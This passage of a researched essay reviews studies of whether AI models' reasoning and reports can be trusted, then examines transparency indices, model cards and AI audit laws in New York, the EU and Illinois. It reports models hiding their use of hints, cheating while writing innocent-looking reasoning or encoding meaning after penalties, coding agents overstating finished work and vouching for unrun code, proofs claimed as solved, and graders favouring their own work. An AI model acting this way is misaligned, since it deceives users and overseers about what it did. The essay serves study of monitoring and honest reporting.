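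Young also found that acknowledgments of the hint often did not reach the user. In a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. Young calls this suppression, but a final answer is normally a short summary, so brevity could explain part of the gap.

Anthropic had meanwhile stopped relying on the test. In the September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety document published with the model, Anthropic wrote that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness", because recent models no longer regularly misbehaved in the way the tests required. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, challenged this in a 2026 post, *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*. All 30 models it tested, including Claude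 Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, still followed hints. The newest GPT models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. But users can see only a summary of those models' reasoning, so some of the omissions may come from the summary.

Neither Redwood nor Young could reproduce the 39% disclosure rate for DeepSeek-R1. Young measured 74.8%, but with more explicit hints, which may have been easier to mention. Redwood also gave the same texts to two judges. Claude 3 Opus produced a rate close to Anthropic's, while the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 found far more disclosure. Nobody has an answer key that would show which judge is right. Disclosure rates therefore depend partly on the judge, which makes rates from different studies hard to compare.

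AI agents also pick up information from emails, files and other sources outside the user's messages. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each prompt contained a clue to the user's politics or other preferences. The clue appeared, in identical wording, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool the model had supposedly called. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as a browsing history, that the model had to interpret.

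They measured unverbalized adoption, the share of answers that follow the preference when the reasoning never states a decision to do so:

UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR)

CFR is the share of answers that follow the preference, and VCR is the share of those answers whose reasoning states the decision. If CFR is 50% and VCR is 60%, UAR is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6), or 20%.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the clue came from a tool than when it came from a message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between message and tool. Some answers may have matched the preference by coincidence, since each question had two sides and roughly half the answers took the preferred one. But Gema and colleagues counted only cases where the model had taken no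 firm position without the clue, and coincidence would not explain why the same words had different effects depending on where they appeared.

### What an omitted hint shows

Critics of the hint test accept that models leave hints out of their explanations but dispute what this shows. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that a short text cannot list every influence on a computation spread across a whole network. An omission may therefore make the explanation incomplete rather than false.

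They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, which didn't mention the hint in at least 80% of cases. They then replaced each of these chains of thought with three dots and asked for the answer again. If the answer changed, the replaced text must have contributed to the original answer. This happened in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in as many as 60% in one. So the written reasoning can affect the answer even when it doesn't mention the hint.

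But a model's written reasoning can affect its answer and still mislead. If a hint favouring B leads the model to write down only the arguments for B, and those arguments settle the answer, a reader would not learn why the reasoning was one-sided. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes unfaithful reasoning this way, as a series of plausible steps that hidden information has biased in one direction. This fits another of Redwood's findings, that models disclosed correct hints less often than wrong ones, because a correct answer is easier to argue for convincingly without mentioning the hint.

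Zaman and Srivastava also generated many chains of thought for each question and calculated the chance that at least one out of k would mention the hint. For one model and the professor's hint, this chance approached 90% at k = 16. The other two models stayed below 50%, and more samples made little difference when the hint was in the metadata. They take the rise as a sign of incompleteness. But a model that mentions a hint only 10% of the time has a 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent attempts. An evaluator usually reads just one attempt, which for this model would not mention the hint 90% of the time.

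### Tasks that require written working

A model can copy an answer from a simple hint without writing out any reasoning. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested hints that take work to use. It gave models mathematics problems that they had failed ten times out of ten, along with hints to the answers. One hint was a programmer's note giving the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. To use it, a model has to count the phrase's 54 characters and add the two numbers.

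METR examined 21,272 runs with clues too complex for the models to use without written reasoning. Only three were plausible cases of a model neither showing its steps nor mentioning the clue. This is strong evidence that models write out their reasoning when they need it, but not that they admit to using clues, because METR also passed a model that worked through a clue but said the numbers had come to it in a dream. When METR required the models to mention the clue, they didn't do so reliably, even with complex clues.

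A monitor may be able to detect that a model used a clue even if the model doesn't admit it. METR had another model read the reasoning without seeing the clue, and this monitor caught 99.3% of the runs that used one but also wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. If 10 of 1,000 runs used a clue, the monitor would catch all or nearly all of them but raise about 38 false alarms, so most of its alarms would be false.

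In 2026, Dhoot's *LLM CoTs remain monitorable* reported a similar pattern in 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A simple hint states the wrong answer outright, while a complex one requires the model to calculate it. For example, a complex hint might give the answer as "(X + D) mod 4", with X = 23, D = 3 and the options numbered from A = 0. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which means C. All the models silently followed simple hints 3 to 38 percentage points more often than chance would explain. With complex hints, the largest excess was 5 points.

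Whether a task needs written working depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply multi-digit numbers without writing anything, but most of the other models couldn't. As models improve, they may be able to do more tasks without written working. So far, models often show their working even when they don't need to. Across all of Dhoot's combinations of model and task, models that followed a hint concealed it less than 30% of the time.

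On easy tasks, much of a model's stated method may be unnecessary to its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) deleted individual steps from models' reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. On tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive, fewer than 18% of the steps written by general-purpose models were necessary. For OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, 74% to 88% of steps were necessary on five of six tasks.

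A model's chain of thought can mislead a reader even when the model needs it to do the task. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves limits on what a model can do without the content of its chain of thought, but the proofs do not require that content to be readable. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) adds that reasoning a model depends on can still contain a wrong derivation. It also lists experiments in which training made the chain of thought a less reliable record of the model's method. Penalising bad reasoning produced models that cheated while writing innocent-looking reasoning, and penalising particular phrases led models to encode what they meant. A model rewarded for meeting the checklist item "does not mention cheating" is therefore likely to stop mentioning cheating before it stops cheating.

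### Proofs marked by experts

Asking a model for its method can also expose shallow work behind a correct answer. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a model had to count the items in a long string. It gave up at 93 and wrote, "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was right. Someone who marked only the answer would have concluded that the model could count to 198.

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to competition mathematics. Models were doing about as well as top human competitors in contests that ask only for a number. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) asks for full proofs, so the researchers gave its six problems to 11 reasoning models in spring 2025, four times each. Two experts marked each proof out of 7, for a maximum total of 42. The best model averaged 12.6 points, and seven of the 11 got 2 or fewer.

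The proofs often skipped a crucial step by calling it trivial, or assumed that a pattern in small cases always held. The models nearly always claimed to have solved the problem. Only OpenAI's o3 admitted failure, in two attempts.

Petrov and colleagues then asked three models to mark the same proofs, with the marking scheme and a correct solution in front of them.

| Model that wrote the proofs | Marked by experts | Marked by o3-mini | Marked by o4-mini |
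|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original version) | 2.0 | 19.3 | 6.4 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

o3-mini marked generously and also put the models in the wrong order, rating its own nearly worthless proofs above the best ones. Generous marks would do little harm if the order were right. Only readers who could follow the method could tell from it that the work was shallow. Claude 3.7, the third marker, also overrated the proofs. o4-mini's marks were closer to the experts', but it favoured other OpenAI models.

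Unlike a chain of thought, a proof is itself the work readers want, so they can check it line by line without knowing how the model found it. Whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning hardly matters. Low marks on the USAMO show that the models could not yet prove the results, not that they had misreported their thinking.

The scores soon went out of date. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 2.0 to 12.6 points with its May update, though that version appeared after the problems had been published, so its training data might have included solutions. In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini had officially reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites that announcement and a paper whose title claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro was capable of winning gold. If that claim is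 right, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 10.3 points in spring partly reflected how the researchers had run it.

### Coding agents' reports of their own work

Unlike a proof, a coding agent's statement that "all tests pass" doesn't contain its own evidence, but the agent's log of commands and results can show whether it is true. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared such reports with the logs from real sessions between developers and agents. Of 435 randomly sampled reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more.

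A claim counted as unfaithful if the log contradicted it or did not establish it. Some of these claims may therefore have been true, so the 37% figure is not the share of reports in which agents lied. Reports averaged almost six checkable claims each, and the accuracy figures that Yang and colleagues published for their detector imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful.

In a separate set of 339 false claims, all of which a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted, 69% overstated what the agent's work had achieved. Only 6% misreported the result of a check, and 4% misreported whether or when the agent had done something, or what that action had changed. Users may notice a program that still fails more readily than an invented test, so the true shares could differ. Even so, agents seem to fabricate work outright less often than they overstate what real work achieved. One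 agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to the wrong repository. It could still have truthfully ticked a checklist item on passing tests.

*AgentSWE* (2026) found clearer examples of unperformed checks when coding agents had to build or improve other agents. Nine final reports made claims that the logs did not support, and all nine described the work as complete. In four of them, the agent vouched for code it had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, described the output of a file that differed from every version it had run. The logs contradicted none of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion. As with the trial authors, admitted shortcomings therefore deserve more trust than assurances that the work was done.

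Deliberate shortcuts appear to be rarer. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent configurations small jobs that had a right solution and a shortcut that only looked finished. In 12 runs each, most configurations never reported a job as done after taking the shortcut, and the two worst did so twice. The tasks were short and had one-line instructions, so they left less room for error than the long sessions Yang and colleagues studied.

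Checking reports against logs works fairly well. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the complete log and asked it to find any unfaithful claims in the report. It found 60% of them, and 79% of its alarms were correct. With instructions based on the kinds of false claim the researchers had identified, it found 87%, and 91% of its alarms were correct. Some of the remaining false alarms came from excessive strictness. In one case, an agent said that an installation command had created a file, as that command normally does, and the detector flagged the claim because nobody had checked afterwards. Looking for the file takes seconds, whereas when users challenged an unfaithful claim, resolving it took a further 4.3 user messages and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time on average.

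## Disclosure checklists for AI developers and users

Users can compare a coding agent's report with its log, but outsiders seldom see the records behind what language model companies report about their own work. Researchers and lawmakers have responded with lists of what companies should disclose. Like the author checklists at machine learning conferences, most of these lists depend on what the company chooses to say about itself.

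### What a transparency score counts

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) rated ten companies that develop foundation models, the large AI models on which other products are built. It used 100 indicators, each worth one point, covering the resources that went into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. One indicator is whether the developer discloses the size of its model.

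The source of the information has changed with each edition. In 2023, the researchers searched for information the companies had made public. In 2024, they had companies submit reports addressing every indicator. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six others, including Anthropic and xAI, with help from an AI agent.

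Two researchers score each indicator independently and settle disagreements by discussion. In 2025, they initially agreed on 89.4% of the scores. Each company then sees its draft scores and can correct them or disclose more, which raised the average score by 9.7 points that year. A score therefore depends partly on how much effort a company puts into working with the researchers.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
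|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Source of the information | Researchers' search | Companies' reports | 7 companies' reports, researchers' search for 6 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Indicators unchanged from the previous edition | | 100 | 9 |

The rise in 2024 was at least partly real, because the indicators were the same and companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of them. But the 14 companies were those willing to submit a report, so they may have been more open than the rest.

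The fall in 2025 is much harder to interpret. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and 36 were modified, split or merged versions of old ones. Some became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for a vague description of its model's abilities, such as "text generation", but now must list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. The 2025 edition also included xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time, and xAI scored only 14.

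Scores also fell at companies that had taken part before, by 2 points at Amazon and 37 at Mistral, so the new companies can't explain the whole drop. But the indicators had changed too, and a company could have lost points while disclosing as much as the year before. Individual disclosures are better evidence of a retreat. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Measuring the trend properly would require rescoring the 2024 reports on the 2025 indicators.

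A missing point doesn't always mean that a company kept something secret. For each of the six companies that submitted no report, the AI agent found information on 8 to 17 indicators that the researchers had overlooked, even though they knew exactly what to look for. The researchers probably missed things in 2023 too, when they had no agent, though companies could object to their scores.

A developer can also earn a point without disclosing the fact it covers. A developer that rents its computers can now earn the point for energy use by stating that it doesn't have the figure and naming the cloud company that does. This gives developers less reason to invent a number, much as the Nature journals' scoring gave researchers less reason to claim blinding. But someone who sees only the total score can't tell whether a developer disclosed its energy use or said it didn't have the figure.

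### Why a described safeguard may not work

Several indicators concern mitigations, the safeguards that a developer builds into a model. Eight of the 13 companies listed theirs in 2025, and five of those explained which risk each safeguard addresses. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of whether their safeguards work, and no company gave outsiders enough detail to repeat such tests.

Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse requests for help making a pathogen, discloses this, and rightly earns a point for it. If users can get the same help by rewording the request, the disclosure is still true and the developer keeps the point, but the public is no safer. This is means-ends decoupling, and a transparency score cannot reveal it because the researchers score what the developer disclosed without testing the safeguard.

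The indicator on effectiveness has a similar limit. Under its wording, a developer that tests its safeguards and discloses the result should get the point even if the result is poor. That is sensible in a measure of openness, but it means Anthropic's 80% for model mitigations doesn't measure how safe its model is.

Companies also disclose more about what sells their products than about risks. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, while four published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released the model. None adequately disclosed how much the training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers cannot rule out data leakage.

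### What developers write on model cards

A model card is a short document that describes a model under standard headings, such as training and limitations. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In October 2022 the site had 74,970 models, and 32,111 of them (43%) had a card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

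Liang and colleagues used an automated keyword search to determine which sections each card contained. The table shows the share of cards with each section.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers already know how they trained a model, so the training section takes little effort. The evaluation section requires them to test the model, and the limitations section requires them to look for faults and publish them. The pattern is what one would expect if developers write down what is easy and flattering, although many of these models were probably small experiments that their developers did not expect anyone to use.

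A section can also be present without containing much. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections discussed results, which would be about 4% of all cards, though the method may have missed results given only in tables. Among the most downloaded models, 89.2% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model is not for production use. Such a sentence fits almost any card, like the medical disclaimers that language models learned to add during training.

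Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 matched a template that model-building software fills in automatically, so nobody had to think about the environment to produce them. They may still be among the more reliable sections, because software that estimates emissions during training lacks a developer's motive to look good.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) looked at 100 cards from the same site and found that over 90% included evaluation metrics. Its sample was much smaller and the two studies defined their categories differently, so this does not show that evaluation sections became six times as common. Coverage was still uneven in the later study, since over 80% of the cards did not address interpretability, meaning how people can understand the model's workings.

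Liang and colleagues also tested whether documentation changes how much people use a model. A Hugging Face employee, who was one of the paper's authors, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes. The researchers compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models that got no new card:

effect = change in downloads with a new card − change in downloads without one

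They added the cards in two batches, a week apart. In the first batch of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the models without new cards, so there was no sign of an effect. In the second batch of 16, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change.

Liang and colleagues' suggestion that the Thanksgiving holiday hid the effect in the first batch is not convincing, because Thanksgiving also fell within the three weeks after the second batch, and the comparison models were measured over the same holiday. With so few models, chance is at least as likely an explanation. Downloads are also a poor measure of whether a card works, because a good limitations section should persuade some people not to use the model, which would count as a failure by that measure.

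### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 imposes disclosure requirements on some users of AI rather than on its developers. The city enacted it in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. It applies to employers that use software to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. These employers must have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the software.

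The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, race and ethnicity.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. According to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the city's guidance is that employers don't have to act on the result. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.5 has therefore complied, though it may have given rejected candidates evidence for a lawsuit under another law. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules largely let auditors decide how to gain access to the software, what evidence to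 collect and how to interpret it. So two competent auditors could reach different results for the same software.

The employer also makes the first decision about whether the law applies. If a company's software scores every applicant and a recruiter reads the applications with the scores beside them, the company may conclude that the software only informs the recruiter's judgement, so there is nothing to audit. The company does not have to publish that conclusion.

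In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look up 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may have used no such software, may have decided that theirs fell outside the law, or may have broken it. Outsiders cannot tell which, so the researchers called this "null compliance".

Nearly all the audits the researchers found reported impact ratios above 0.8. Hiring software in general may be mostly fair by this measure, but the published audits are weak evidence of that, because an employer with a bad result has a strong reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it, or to stop using the software before posting anything.

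The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has had the same difficulty. The New York State Comptroller published an audit of its enforcement in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective" because the agency handled complaints poorly and reviewed employers' compliance inaccurately. The Comptroller's press release, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished, states that the agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

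According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the agency had found one. The instances are only "potential" because the state's auditors also had to guess at some of what employers were doing. Still, most of the difference must come from how carefully each side looked. In terms of the earlier model, v was very low, and an employer could lower it further by posting nothing.

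*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that the agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), by November 2026 the agency had a larger budget, more staff and a commissioner with an early interest in algorithmic decisions. These changes may well improve enforcement, but law firms have a commercial interest in warning employers about it. More staff would help most if they investigated employers that had posted nothing, instead of checking the few that had posted an audit.

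### Reporting how a developer ran its tests

If a developer reports that its model answered 60% of a set of virology questions correctly, a reader can't interpret the score without knowing how human experts scored and whether the model refused any questions. A refusal lowers the score even when the model could have answered correctly, so someone who gets around the refusals could have a more capable assistant than the report suggests.

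*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, sets out a standard for reporting such tests. Its 28 criteria, in six categories, cover benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Developers can use it as a checklist when writing a report, and outsiders can use it to judge whether a report has enough detail. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to three reports from spring 2025, written before the standard existed, so outsiders can use it without the developer's cooperation.

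This standard is considerably better than awarding a single point for publishing a risk evaluation, because an expert who knows how the developer ran a test can see what is wrong with it. But like CONSORT, it covers only reporting, so a reader still cannot tell whether the developer ran the test as described.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes some way towards closing that gap. The code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary means of complying with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter send a model report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, when they release one of the most capable models. The report has to explain:

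- why the company considers the model safe enough to release
- how it ran and scored its tests, and how it got the model to perform at its best
- what safeguards it uses and how they might fail
- what independent evaluators found, if any took part

The company must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five examples are too few to check a score, but they can reveal that the questions were trivial or that the model was refusing to answer. Because the company picks the examples itself, a dishonest company could pick ones that look good, but doing so is riskier because the AI Office can ask for more.

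The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish a summary of the report only when it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher on the transparency index, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. The code probably caused little of this difference, because companies prepared their reports for the index in May and June 2025, before the code came out.

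### Who can check the reports

The AI Act's requirements also apply to companies that have not signed the code, such as Meta, which declined to. The Commission has been able to enforce these requirements since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer and, if these are not enough to establish compliance, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk. The Commission can therefore repeat a test instead of reading about it, which matters more for the gap between record and substance than any addition to the model report would. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

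In the United States, Illinois instead requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement comes from its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, and applies to companies with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The act is the first American law to require an audit of how developers manage catastrophic risks. DLA Piper (2026) calls it the only American AI law that requires a third-party audit, but Local Law 144 also requires one.

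| | European Union | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The Commission or experts it appoints | An auditor the developer hires |
| When | Whenever the Commission uses its powers, since August 2026 | Every year, from January 2028 |
| What they can examine | Documents, the model and its source code | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

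A developer with revenue of $10 billion could face a fine of $300 million in the EU but at most $3 million for a repeated violation in Illinois. The Illinois penalty may still be enough for developers that care about their reputation, since they must publish a redacted copy of the audit report. As of late 2026, however, the Illinois law does not require any developer to undergo an audit.

The law provides some protection against lenient auditors. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the developer and auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and that the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat chose and paid theirs.

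Lawyers also describe the scope of the audit differently. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, write that it covers the developer's compliance with the law's obligations in general. Morrison Foerster and Wilson Sonsini write that it covers the requirements about the developer's safety framework. On the narrower reading, the auditor might not have to check whether the developer reported serious incidents within the required 72 hours.

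A further weakness is that each developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous and the safeguards it will then apply. Cooley (2026) describes the law as a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to demonstrate that their procedures operate as intended. An audit of those procedures can catch policy-practice decoupling, such as when a developer promises to test every model and skips one. It is much less likely to catch a developer that keeps its promises but sets the threshold too high or relies on a test that misses the danger.

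Two proposals could change who audits AI developers. Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification organisations, and a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee them. Developers would still hire their own auditors. A lenient auditor could lose its licence, but a similar threat was not enough to keep auditors honest in Gujarat.
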